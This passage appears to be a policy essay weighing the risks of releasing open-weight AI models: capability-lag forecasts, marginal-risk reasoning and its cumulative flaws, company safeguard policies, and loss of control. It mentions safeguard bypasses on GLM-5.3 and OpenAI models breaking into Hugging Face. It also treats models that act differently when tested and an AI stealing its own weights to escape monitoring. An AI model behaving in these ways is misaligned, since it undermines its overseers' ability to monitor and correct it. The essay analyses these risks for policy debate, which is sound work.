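Much of the concern about hacking centers on two closed models from April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If open models continued to trail closed ones by the four to seven months AISI reported, they would match these two between August and November 2026. Barry's estimate of six to seven months gives October or November.

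AISI warns against using its figure in this way, because the April models improved unusually fast. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, and that both April models were well above that trend. If they were one doubling ahead of it and open models kept improving at the old rate, catching up would take another 4.7 months, which moves the date to between the end of 2026 and the spring of 2027. Open developers might catch up sooner, for example by training on the closed models' outputs.

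Kimi K3 was still well behind in July, which fits either forecast. In September, Anthropic's researchers described GLM-5.3 as strong at building attack tools, which would favour the earlier dates, though Anthropic competes with GLM-5.3's developer. The forecasts differ by only a few months. Under either one, companies have less than a year after a new hacking ability appears in a closed model to fix their systems before criminals can download something similar. Opponents can fairly cite this as evidence that the danger is close, but a forecast of ability doesn't show that any damage has occurred.

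### Recorded misuse

The best-documented cases of serious misuse so far involve closed models. According to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, Anthropic disclosed in late 2025 that someone had used its Claude models in a large espionage campaign, with the AI doing 80% to 90% of the work. The models that broke into Hugging Face were OpenAI's, and the five users who sought help with pathogens or toxins were using Claude.

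The public record mostly shows that people have prepared open models for misuse. People have removed the refusals from thousands of versions, and Chinese military researchers have reportedly used Meta's models. Neither shows that an open model has contributed to a large attack.

These cases count against the idea that keeping weights private prevents misuse, but they do not show that people misuse closed models more often than open ones. Anthropic could disclose the espionage campaign only because it hosts Claude; the developer of an open model would not have seen it. A tally of known cases therefore makes open models look safer than they are, by an unknown amount. Very large losses would be hard to miss whatever tool caused them, so the record is better evidence that open models have not caused a catastrophe than that they have not added a steady amount of smaller crime.

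We could learn little about pandemic risk even from an accurate record, because the feared event is so rare. Nobody has publicly traced an epidemic to help from an AI model. Suppose open models had been good enough to help for two years, and such epidemics happened at random at a steady rate. Two years without one would rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 1.5 a year. Every serious estimate is far below that. At 1% a year, the top of Righetti's range for lone attackers with AI help, the chance of no such epidemic in two years would be 98%. At the 0.33% that would account for Greenblatt's estimate of 100,000 deaths a year, it would be more than 99%. Supporters of open release therefore cannot treat the lack of an attack as evidence that the estimates are too high, and waiting a few more years would not let opponents test them.

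## Whether risk should be judged against what is already available

OpenAI justified releasing gpt-oss partly by showing that other open models already did about as well on most biology tests. This is an argument from marginal risk, the danger a release adds to what is already available. The argument is reasonable for a single release, since blocking a model that adds no danger does little good. Critics reply that after a few years of releases, a developer can nearly always point to an existing model about as dangerous as its own.

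### The six steps

The best-known method for assessing marginal risk comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. Some of the 25 researchers worked for organisations that publish or host open models, such as Meta, EleutherAI and Hugging Face. They define marginal risk as the extent to which open models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond that from closed models or older technology such as web search. They adapted their method from computer security, and an analyst should apply it to one kind of misuse at a time:

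1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without open models.
4. Give evidence of what open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues used these steps to check seven studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and found six of them incomplete. One was the Llama 2 experiment by Gopal, Esvelt and their co-authors, which identified a threat but did not describe the existing risk or give evidence of what open models added to it. Kapoor and colleagues stress that an incomplete analysis may still be correct, but can't show on its own that open models have made the world more dangerous.

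The method can also count against open models. Kapoor and colleagues applied it to fake sexual images of real people, which people had long made with Photoshop and simpler AI tools. Open image models made such images much easier for unskilled people to produce, could be fine-tuned to depict a particular person, and ran on a laptop or phone, where no company could block a request. The researchers concluded that the marginal risk was considerable and hard to defend against.

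A 2024 paper found that open models posed a low marginal risk in the automated discovery of software flaws, because attackers had used automated tools for years and defenders could use the same tools with better access to their own systems. This finding assumed that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. That assumption needs to be checked again, because by July 2026 an open model could take over a small simulated company network unaided.

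Kapoor and colleagues also say that their method cannot settle whether to release a model. It does not weigh the benefits of release against the risks, and it cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of yet.

### How the US government and AI companies use the idea

The NTIA, the US agency to which MIRI sent its 2024 comments, received 332 responses and found that commenters generally supported an analysis of marginal risk. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), published that July, counts a risk as marginal only if it meets three conditions:

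- It is greater for open models than for closed ones.
- It is greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines, and from AI models too small for the report to cover.
- It comes from future open models, over and above those already public.

The third condition exists because a restriction works best on unreleased models. NTIA concluded that the evidence did not show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act. It also warned that releasing an unsafe system is not wise just because equally unsafe ones already exist.

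Some AI companies have gone further than the NTIA and reserved the right to relax their safeguards if a competitor releases a comparable model with weaker ones. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the safety frameworks that 13 organisations had published by October 2025 and found that at least six referred, openly or by implication, to marginal risk relative to competitors' models.

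| Company | Date of framework | Relevant rule |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 2025 | May lower safeguards if another developer passes, or is about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | May adjust safeguards if another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | May adjust security for a model no more capable than public ones with weaker security |
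| Meta | February 2025 | Treats a model as critical only if a catastrophe would not occur without that particular model |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | Considers what a model adds to available tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | February 2025 | Considers uplift beyond public research and existing tools |

Only Anthropic and OpenAI gave reasons in any detail. Anthropic said its own contribution to the risk would be small in such a case, and it promised to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. OpenAI promised to confirm the facts rigorously, announce any change, and stay more protective than the other developer. It would make a change only if doing so did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, had allowed it to loosen restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and after consulting government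 authorities.

These rules could make an open release more dangerous than the model's own abilities would make it. Users can strip the safeguards from published weights, so a highly capable open model is an obvious example of a competitor with weaker protection. If its release led several companies to relax the safeguards on their closed models, the added risk would include the effects of those decisions, which a comparison of benchmark scores would not measure.

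Relaxing some safeguards would do little harm. Guarding a model's weights against theft, for example, adds little safety if anyone can download an equally capable model. According to Williams and colleagues, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI appears to let companies consider open models when deciding how well to protect their weights. They found it less clear whether companies could weaken other safeguards, such as those against misuse, on the same grounds.

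### How ten small increases add up

The most common objection to judging releases by marginal risk is that each release raises the baseline for the next. Bengio and colleagues, who do not recommend banning open weights, warn in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that small increases in risk can add up to a large one even if each seems acceptable. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* repeats the warning, although its co-author Zhipu AI publishes near-frontier weights.

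*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* traces the problem to the choice of baseline, the situation a developer compares its model with. A "pre-AI" baseline leaves out modern AI, for instance by including only the technology of 2023, while a "post-AI" baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. The paper found that developers did not consistently say which they used, and warned against a drift towards post-AI baselines.

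Suppose the chance of an AI-assisted pandemic starts at 0.1% a year, and that such a pandemic would kill 30 million people, Greenblatt's figure for Covid-19. Developers publish ten models, one after another. Each raises the current risk by 10%, which a rule treats as small enough to accept.

| Releases so far | Yearly risk | Rise since the last release | Rise since the start | Expected deaths a year |
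|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100% | | | 30,000 |
| 1 | 0.110% | 10% | 10% | 33,000 |
| 4 | 0.146% | 10% | 46% | 43,900 |
| 5 | 0.161% | 10% | 61% | 48,300 |
| 10 | 0.259% | 10% | 159% | 77,800 |

Every release passes, but the total risk rises to 2.6 times its starting level (1.1 multiplied by itself ten times). Because each release adds 10% to a growing total, the first adds 3,000 expected deaths a year and the tenth adds about 7,100. With ten such releases every year, the risk would be 17 times its original level after three years. These figures assume that defences do not improve, and real releases would vary, with some adding nothing.

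A stricter limit would not solve the problem. *marginal risk is bs*, a post in machine learning professor David Krueger's newsletter, points out that developers can pass by taking smaller steps at the same overall pace. If the rule allowed increases of only 5%, twenty releases that each raised the risk by 4.9% would bring it to 2.6 times its starting level. The post is about building frontier AI in general, but this objection applies equally to publishing weights.

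A fixed baseline would stop this drift. A regulator could measure every release against the original 0.1% and limit the total increase across all developers. If the limit were 50%, the first four releases would pass and the fifth would fail. Williams and colleagues list the models available in 2023 as one possible fixed baseline. The Krueger post considers a related rule, a cap on how fast a developer may increase the risk, but says nobody seems to have proposed one.

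A shared budget would require someone to track the total, which no single developer can do reliably. It would also give developers a reason to publish early, before others used it up. The fifth developer could fairly complain that its model increased risk by no greater a percentage than the four that passed.

A fixed baseline can also lead to a pointless refusal. If the fifth model can do only what the fourth already does, blocking it protects few people, because the fourth cannot be withdrawn. A regulator should compare a model with what is available now to work out what refusing it would achieve, but needs a fixed baseline to decide whether the total danger has become too great. The rising-baseline objection therefore refutes developers who treat a small increase in risk as proof that the total is acceptable, but it does not refute the use of marginal risk itself.

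The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* avoids only part of this problem. It recommends the most intensive testing for open models that exceed the closed frontier, standard tests for those level with it, and simpler tests for those well below it. But the frontier moves. OpenAI began treating ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology in July 2025, and by December 2026 an open model with the same abilities would be 17 months behind. It might count as well below the frontier and get only the simpler tests, although it would be no less useful to an attacker than in 2025. The framework also sets fixed "red lines" that should stop a release and recommends that developers periodically review cumulative trends, but the simpler tests might not detect that a model had crossed a red line.

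### When developers cite each other

Two companies can each use the other's model to excuse releasing their own. Suppose both plan to publish models that would be equally helpful to someone making a virus. Each can truthfully say that the other's model will soon be public, so its own release would add almost no risk. If both go ahead, the public faces a serious danger for which neither company accepts responsibility.

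Williams and colleagues use the analogy of a worker who worked in five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two was enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner could say the worker would have died even without exposure at their mine. Courts in some countries would still hold every owner liable. A company that relaxed its safeguards because a competitor had done so might face a similar claim, particularly if it had already recognised the risk.

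A reader of the Krueger post gives an example in which three developers each have an 80% chance of building a superintelligence that could kill everyone, and the first one built has only a 10% chance of being safe enough not to. The chance of catastrophe is 89.3%. Without one of the developers it would be 86.4%, so each can say that it adds less than three percentage points. But if none of them built the system, this danger would not exist.

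This objection is more serious than the one about the rising baseline, because each company may have calculated its own marginal risk correctly. It shows that marginal risk is a poor test when companies apply it separately to decisions they could make together. A regulator with authority over all of them could compare a world with all the releases to a world with none, and would then count the combined danger of the releases as marginal risk. A government that controls only some developers cannot do this as easily.

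Companies may also underestimate how much risk a second dangerous model adds. According to Williams and colleagues, the risk of misuse stays the same only if would-be attackers know about the first model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing by using both. They doubt the first two conditions and consider the third unlikely, since two models may have different strengths. Accidents also tend to increase with the number of users. If more people use a model that gives bad medical advice, more of them will probably come to harm, even if another model is just as bad.

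The availability of a closed model is a particularly weak justification for releasing an equally dangerous open one, because the closed model's owner can still withdraw it. Kapoor and colleagues partly account for this by allowing analysts to compare an open release with hosted access to the same model. They add that analysts should examine how well the hosted model's safeguards work rather than assume it is safe.

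### The demand for proof

The NTIA raised a further objection to its own approach, that evidence strong enough to justify restrictions might emerge only after developers had released the models. Researchers mostly study models that are already public, and their results provide little evidence of what the next one will add.

Missing evidence is a bigger problem when policymakers allow release until someone proves harm. Kapoor and colleagues recommend that policymakers consider further intervention once researchers have reduced the uncertainty and shown that the marginal risk is significant. MIRI puts the burden of proof on the developer, and wrote in 2024 that there was no rigorous way to weigh the costs and benefits of publishing weights. If MIRI is right, "no evidence of marginal risk" may mean only that nobody has measured it well. Kapoor and colleagues found evidence missing from six studies,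 which is a reason for more research but does not show that the models were safe.

Supporters of the method can reply that researchers can estimate marginal risk before any attack occurs by running controlled trials. A developer can also test a maliciously fine-tuned version of its model before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The NTIA also suggested using the abilities of closed models as an early warning, since open models are likely to match them within months or years. At the lag seen in 2026, this would give governments a few months' notice.

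The objection is therefore strongest against people who want to see actual damage first. The industry letter of July 2026 came close to this position when it called for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". For a possible pandemic, that standard could mean waiting until many people had died. Marginal risk measures danger but does not settle who should have to prove what, or how strong the proof should be. Someone can therefore use it without waiting for demonstrated harm, for instance by requiring developers to show before release that a model adds little risk.

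### Risks with no earlier equivalent

Comparing a model's risks with those of older technology works best when both pose the same kind of danger. An analyst can ask whether a model explains virology better than a textbook does, but it is hard to find a baseline for misalignment because textbooks and search engines have no goals of their own that could conflict with their users' wishes.

Kapoor and colleagues limit their method to deliberate misuse and say in a footnote that they do not consider "speculative AI takeover scenarios". The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* also excludes loss of control, because its authors found no substantial evidence that open release makes it more likely than closed release does. Both documents can help in assessing misuse, but a finding under either one that a model adds little risk does not show whether the model is misaligned.

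The choice of baseline makes an especially large difference to the added risk from misaligned models. If the baseline is a world without modern AI, all of the risk from these models counts as added. One more model may seem to add little if several companies already have such models, but Williams and colleagues doubt this. They write that if one model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, a second could double that chance, and that escaped models might make each other more dangerous.

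The chance would almost double, to 1.99%, if the two risks were independent, but they may not be. The Krueger post observes that developers use similar technology, so if one model is unsafe, the others probably are too. A second model might then add much less than 1%. Nobody has good enough data to choose between these estimates. Without a baseline, developers cannot yet use marginal risk to show that the danger of misalignment is small, though the comparison is possible in principle.

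### Search engines and textbooks

The best argument for judging risk against what is already available is that every standard without this comparison is too strict. Criminals use search engines, and a microbiology textbook might help a terrorist. If any possible contribution to a serious crime were enough to forbid publication, governments would have to forbid both. The NTIA says that considering marginal risk helps avoid rules for open models that are unduly stricter than those for other systems with similar risks and benefits.

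Firm opponents of open release also compare AI models with what is already available. MIRI's 2024 test was whether a model gave meaningful help with a dangerous task. MIRI also suggested that AI might be more useful than a search engine to someone planning an attack, because it can combine information and adapt an explanation to the user. Gopal and colleagues made a similar claim about the effort a model saves. These are claims about marginal risk, with the tools available before AI as the baseline. The disagreement is therefore about which baseline to use, how much added risk to accept, and who should have to provide the evidence.

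Other industries compare new products with existing ones without letting the least careful company set the standard. Williams and colleagues describe a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must be no more dangerous than the best existing ones. They find it hard to imagine a regulator allowing an aviation company to weaken its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. A similar rule for AI would compare each new model with the safest way of providing the same benefits, which for a highly capable model might be hosted access.

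Kimi K3 shows how much the choice of baseline can matter. In July 2026 it got six steps further through a simulated attack, on average, than GLM-5.2, an open model released a month earlier. A year before, gpt-oss had failed on every simulated network when given no hints. The networks were different, so the results are not strictly comparable, but the change over a year was clearly much larger than the change over a month. A developer that reported only the comparison with GLM-5.2 would accurately describe what its own release added, but would omit most of the year's increase in the capability of downloadable models.

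## Whether to concede that today's open models are safe

Many opponents of open release have said that the open-weight models available at the time did not pose catastrophic risk. PauseAI said this about GPT-4-era models, and Esvelt wrote in May 2025 that open-weight models remained less capable "for the moment". Supporters of open release can fairly ask why anyone should restrict models that even critics consider harmless. Opponents then have to decide whether the admission is still true, and whether they can make it without seeming to approve the next release.

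### What opponents have admitted

MIRI made the most explicit concession in its March 2024 comments to the NTIA. It wrote that current AI systems probably did not pose the risks it was concerned with, namely loss of human control and catastrophes caused by careless or malicious users. Its main reason was that the systems were not powerful enough, rather than any test result or safeguard. That reason stops applying once someone makes a model more powerful, and MIRI expected it not to apply to later systems.

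MIRI said in 2024 that existing models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe, not that they were harmless, and it counted their value to outside researchers in favour of openness. Its statement covered both open and closed models, but only those of early 2024, and open models have long since surpassed them. The statement is therefore not evidence that MIRI considers the open models of 2026 safe.

The blogger thezvi comes closer to refusing to concede that today's open models are safe. In a post from about the end of July 2026, he wrote that open frontier models are unsafe and that "nothing can fix this", because users can easily remove any restriction. He called this a fact about the world and left readers to decide whether open release might still be worthwhile. But he granted that people can disagree about how advanced a model must be before this applies, and that the threshold had proved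 higher than he expected.

His position is closer to MIRI's than it sounds. MIRI called models safe because they could not yet do catastrophic harm, while thezvi calls them unsafe because nobody could prevent that harm once models became capable of it. Someone could hold both views and disagree with either party only about how soon that will happen. thezvi expected open models to match the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos within a year. Defenders would then have to fix enough software flaws in time or suffer the damage.

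*AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, a LessWrong post from February 2026, argues that dangers from open models are already emerging. It criticises a long essay by Amodei on the risks of powerful AI for never mentioning open models, although most of the defences Amodei proposes depend on a company controlling access to the weights. Yet the post does not oppose open models in general or support regulating them today. It calls them one of the few checks on the power of the leading companies, and urges people to look for alternatives to regulation while there is still time.

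The post's evidence about biological weapons comes mostly from closed models. It also quotes a January 2026 study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, which describes models as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices. Since the post estimates that open models are 6 to 12 months behind, this is a good reason to expect danger soon, but it does not show that the open models of February 2026 were dangerous. The post makes a stronger case about a harm that the usual concession leaves out. It reports that authoritarian governments already use open models such as DeepSeek and Kimi for surveillance. This can do great damage to the people being watched, though it is not the kind of catastrophe MIRI meant. A government with its own AI industry, however, would hardly need published weights to do it.

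### Whether the admission survived GLM-5.3

The concession that today's open models are safe became much harder to defend for hacking in August 2026. On 14 August, Zhipu AI announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safeguards, because the model was good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said an open model due at the end of the month would probably make the threat from hackers significantly worse. He did not name the model but linked to GLM-5.3, according to The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills*.

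The delay does not seem to have produced strong safeguards. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts, depending on the test, using simple techniques that all failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. They concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increases what malicious hackers can do, though they noted that defenders can use it too. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, but CAISI had also ranked GLM-5.3 as the open-weight model most capable of hacking.

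An opponent of open release who said in December 2026, without qualification, that today's open models are safe would be claiming more than GLM-5.3's own developer did in August. The tests don't show that GLM-5.3 poses catastrophic risk, since they measured what the model can do rather than harm it has caused, and a tool can make crime considerably easier without making a disaster likely. A more defensible statement would treat each danger separately. Open models still look too weak to automate AI research, as danielms argued, but their safety is less certain in biology and doubtful in hacking.

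### Reasons not to concede

One reason not to concede that today's open models are safe is that no test can yet establish this for a capable model, and developers' own expectations have been unreliable. Zhipu writes on its *GLM-5.3* page that the model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" as the company scaled up the last stage of training. Brockman said OpenAI had underestimated its models too, although both companies could examine their own models more closely than almost anyone else.

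Even a careful safety test is open to doubt if it relies on comparison with a model that may itself be dangerous. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI cleared gpt-oss in biology partly by comparing it with o3, which it had already judged to be below its danger threshold. But in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, Greenblatt thought there was perhaps a 35% chance that o3 was above the thresholds in companies' safety policies if someone drew out its full ability. He noted that no public test ruled out substantial help with weapons. If he is right, it is less reassuring than it appears that gpt-oss was found to be no more dangerous than o3.

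The difficulty of ruling out dangerous abilities is a good reason to call today's open models "probably safe" instead of "safe", but it doesn't justify calling them "unsafe". In 2024, MIRI doubted that anyone could rule out a dangerous ability but still judged catastrophe unlikely.

Another reason is that each release sets a precedent, giving more companies and researchers a stake in the next one and making publication seem normal. In July 2026, for example, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick met several laboratories around the time of the industry letter to discuss how American open models could catch up with Chinese ones, according to an account quoted by thezvi. Strong Chinese releases thus led parts of the government to seek more American ones.

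Legislators can also write new laws to accommodate open release. In the same month, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large AI companies to be able to shut a model down in a crisis. Nobody can shut down published weights, so the bill covers only hosted models. thezvi supports the bill but observes that it in effect gives open models special treatment because they can't be switched off.

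Greenblatt doubts that setting a precedent is worth an early fight. Precedent is also a weak reason to refuse to concede that current models are safe, because releases create users and habits either way. MIRI made the concession and asked for a stricter precedent in the same document. Someone worried about precedent should therefore argue about the rule for later models, and need not exaggerate the danger of current ones.

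Conceding that open models are "safe for now" also leaves open how long that will remain true. If a closed model already has a dangerous ability, the concession holds only until open models catch up, which AISI estimates takes four to seven months in hacking. For a particular set of weights, it can stop holding even sooner, because the weights can be trained further. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 in June and about two months later had GLM-5.3, which scored more than twice as high at exploiting flaws. Both use the same base model, so all of the improvement came from further training. An outsider would have needed Zhipu's data and skill to do the same with the published weights, but nothing in the weights prevented it.

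Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, has given a reason to think the concession could last much longer. In an exchange quoted in the post *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, he imagined a minor laboratory publishing a dangerous model in 2028. He thought governments would probably have vastly more capable AI by then that could find and stop terrorists who used the open model, so the model would be safe because it was far behind theirs. He said he was not confident of this.

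The post replies that this plan requires worldwide surveillance within about two years, which no country could impose alone and few AI leaders would defend in public. It also notes that AI has begun to help with biological weapons before any "army of superintelligences" exists to stop them. This is a strong reply for the next few years, when open models may become dangerous before closed ones can offer the protection Kokotajlo describes. It would be weaker if AI progress became so fast that a few months' lag meant an enormous difference in ability.

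Finally, people who make the concession disagree about when it ends. For MIRI, it ends when a model can meaningfully help someone trying to cause serious harm. Greenblatt would accept considerable harm from misuse and draws the line at models that can speed up AI research or survive on their own. Thinking Machines Lab, an American company that publishes its own models, asks in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) whether the model is safe and whether the "ecosystem" is ready for it. It would choose the most open form of release that the evidence supports, starting with limited access and widening it as defences improve. On this view, the acceptable level of ability can keep rising. That is sensible if defences do improve, but it gives the developer considerable discretion to decide when they have.

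### The price of a false alarm

The main argument for conceding that today's open models are safe is that warnings that do not come true make people ignore later ones. A comment under *Sometimes people say releasing model weights is bad*, an older online discussion, describes how this could happen. Less careful supporters of AI safety denounce each new release, other supporters repeat them, and the more careful ones object without success. A reply puts less blame on supporters, suggesting that people outside the field spread the idea because it makes AI safety look both foolish and dangerous.

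The higher the risk a campaigner claims, the more credibility they lose when releases cause no catastrophe. Suppose a campaigner says every release has the same chance, *r*, of causing a catastrophe, and that a listener is initially 50% confident the campaigner is right and otherwise believes the chance is zero. After *n* releases without a catastrophe, Bayes' rule reduces the listener's confidence to (1 − *r*)ⁿ / [(1 − *r*)ⁿ + 1].

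| Chance of catastrophe claimed for each release | Confidence after 3 quiet releases | Confidence after 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 49% | 47% |
| 5% | 46% | 37% |
| 20% | 34% | 10% |
| 50% | 11% | 0.1% |

If ten open releases pass without a disaster, a campaigner who put the risk of each at 1% loses almost no credibility, while one who put it at 50% is no longer credible. Yet a 1% risk of a pandemic might be enough to justify withholding a model. Opponents can therefore avoid most of the damage to their credibility by giving probabilities instead of calling a release "dangerous", which many people will hear as a prediction that something terrible is about to happen.

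Real audiences are less consistent than this imaginary listener, and they seem to give accurate warnings some credit, though less than one might hope. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required safety measures for the largest models, and the governor vetoed it. thezvi complains that critics still claim the bill would have banned open-source AI, and hold this against safety advocates, although he thinks it would not have meaningfully restricted open models. By July 2026 the policy writer Dean Ball thought that many of the risks the bill was meant to address were visibly occurring, yet thezvi saw most of its critics repeating their old arguments. But the Hugging Face break-in did win over some doubters. The economist Paul Novosad, who had enjoyed making fun of the "doomers" for their bad predictions, said that it went almost exactly as they had predicted.

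Warnings can also earn people credit later. A commenter on Greenblatt's post thinks some people should say in advance that releasing dangerous models is a terrible idea, so that others will trust them after things go wrong. Greenblatt is sympathetic to people who simply say they find such a release unacceptably dangerous, which he distinguishes from advocacy such as lobbying, writing opinion pieces and running campaigns. Scott Alexander similarly suggests on Astral Codex Ten making an honest prediction and taking no action. An opponent can follow this advice without conceding that today's models are safe, and would only have to give up trying to stop their release.

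### GPT-2

The best-known early warning about open weights concerned a model that now looks harmless. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but published only a much smaller version because it feared people would use the full model to mass-produce deceptive text. It then released larger versions in steps and published the full weights in November, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse.

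Sceptics often cite GPT-2 as a false alarm, and it does show that a leading developer could greatly overestimate a model's danger, but it is weaker evidence against caution. OpenAI delayed release to look for signs of misuse, without claiming to know that the model would do serious harm, and then changed its mind. The public lost about nine months of access to a model that few people would miss today, whereas a ban would have been much harder to reverse. The feared harm was also different from the pandemics and cyberattacks that worry opponents now, so OpenAI's mistake is little evidence that they are wrong too.

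GPT-2 also casts doubt on the idea that one cautious release sets a lasting norm. Few developers have copied its nine-month delay, and Zhipu announced a wait of two weeks for a far more capable model. In 2024, MIRI cited GPT-2 as an early example of a trend towards publishing weights, without mentioning the delay.

### Naming a line in advance

Opponents could protect their credibility by stating in advance which ability would make a model too dangerous to publish. They could then concede that weaker models are safe enough without conceding anything about stronger ones, and it would be harder to accuse them of changing the threshold each time a release caused no apparent harm. Supporters of open release would also have to say whether they accept the threshold, and would find it awkward to reject it only after a model had crossed it.

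There may be more agreement on this than the public argument suggests. *Some thoughts on open-source AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims that almost everyone wants great care with models that can design new weapons of mass destruction. Its author thinks the disagreement is over how many procedures to lock in now, because safety advocates and people who want faster progress no longer trust each other. If open models look likely to catch up with closed ones, the author would also require developers to let defenders use a model for a fixed period before publishing its weights. The period would be fixed so that officials or special interests could not extend it indefinitely.

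MIRI draws the line at meaningful help to a malicious person, but the two sides would disagree about what counts as meaningful. A specific test and score would be more useful. For hacking, the threshold could be completing AISI's 32-step simulated attack in at least half of attempts. Kimi K3 fell well short of that in July 2026, while the two strongest closed models passed it. Any such number is somewhat arbitrary, but both sides could see when an open model had reached it.

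A precise line also has weaknesses. The test may measure the wrong thing, as the biology benchmarks may have done, since models that beat most experts on them gave novices little help in the laboratory. A developer could tune a model to score just below the line, or the model could behave differently because it recognised the test. Anyone who names a line also implicitly accepts everything below it, including models that other people could later train past it. Opponents would therefore need to set the line well below the level they fear, but that would bring back part of the credibility problem, because models just above the line would often prove harmless.

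### Safe models, right decisions and the next release

Three claims need separate evidence: the models released so far are safe, releasing them was right, and developers should publish the next one too. People often treat the first as if it implied the other two.

Whether a release was right depends on what the developer could have known at the time and on what the public gained. A developer who publishes a model with a one-in-twenty chance of causing a catastrophe has not made a good decision merely because nothing happened. Greenblatt expects deaths from open models that can help amateurs make biological weapons, so he would reject the claim that these models are safe. He would still accept, with little confidence, that releasing them was right.

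The benefits of past releases are also uncertain. A commenter on Greenblatt's post checked how safety researchers had used DeepSeek's weights and found little sign of work on the full-sized R1 and V3 models. Researchers mostly used much smaller ones, with 8 billion or 32 billion parameters, which a rule against near-frontier release would not have affected. Another participant replied that people also use a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and would probably move to larger ones. If the first commenter is right, safety research is a good reason to release small models but so far a poor reason to release the largest ones.

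Approving the next release requires evidence about the next model. Even someone confident that every open model up to GLM-5.2 was safe and rightly published would have had to judge GLM-5.3 separately, because its ability to exploit flaws had more than doubled. For the same reason, MIRI was consistent in 2024 when it made its admission about existing models but asked for a stricter rule for later ones. An opponent who follows MIRI gives up very little by admitting that an older model was safe, provided the admission names the model, the date and the kind of harm.

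## Whether open weights make loss of control more likely

MIRI worries most about loss of control, in which an AI system pursues goals that nobody gave it and becomes impossible to stop or correct. Unlike misuse, this could happen even if everyone using the system meant well. Barnett and Scher consider it the default outcome if companies build superintelligence soon. On this view, keeping a dangerous open model from terrorists would not be enough, because a well-meaning student could also start a disaster with it.

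### What changes when the weights are public

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Sam Altman told reporters that the company had permanently deactivated the model responsible, according to thezvi. If a model's weights are public, the people running each copy have to shut it down themselves, and the developer may not know who they are.

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* points out that a fix to an open model works only if the developers who build on it choose to adopt it. This is a smaller obstacle to correcting misalignment than to preventing misuse, because a hospital has good reason to install a safer version and a bioterrorist has none. But the hospital has to hear about the fault first, and products built on the old version may run for years without maintenance.

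Some users would also give a model more freedom than its developer intended. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), which argues against publishing the weights of the most capable systems, notes that anyone can build a downloaded model into an autonomous agent with access to tools, without the original developer knowing. In April 2023 an anonymous developer set up an agent called ChaosGPT and told it to destroy humanity, though it did no serious damage. It relied on OpenAI's hosted models, so hosting does not prevent such experiments, but a host can stop one by cutting off access.

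Other users would change the model's behaviour by accident. Casper and colleagues note that even well-meant fine-tuning can bring out harmful behaviour. A safeguard that survived ordinary fine-tuning would therefore be much more useful against this danger than against misuse, because a careless user is not trying to defeat it.

Public weights also remove an obstacle to escape. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI called Sable that secretly steals its own weights and runs a copy that nobody monitors. Kraus (2025) objects in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that better security could prevent such a theft, and that cheap language models could watch a more powerful one for signs of malice. But an open model would not need to steal its weights, because they would already be public. Careful users could still monitor their own copies,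 but nobody could make sure that everyone did.

### Time for alignment research

Barnett and Scher think it may take decades to develop robust methods for alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. If publishing a strong model lets more people build on it, someone may reach superintelligence sooner, leaving less time for alignment research.

Open models trail closed ones, which weakens this argument. A company with a closed model will probably build the first dangerous system, and an open model released months later cannot directly bring that date forward. Open models could still indirectly speed up the leading companies by giving them ideas or making them hurry to stay ahead, or slow them down by reducing the revenue they can spend on training. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

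Open weights would matter more if the leading developers paused. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If China paused too, but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. That developer could save time by starting from the best published weights instead of training its own model.

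A group that has a model's weights would still need skill and computing power to improve it. Cursor improved Kimi K2.5 with extra training, so Scott Alexander's remark on Astral Codex Ten that people can use an open model but not improve upon it is too strong. But few groups could pay for that much training, let alone advance the frontier.

### Why MIRI expects training to fail

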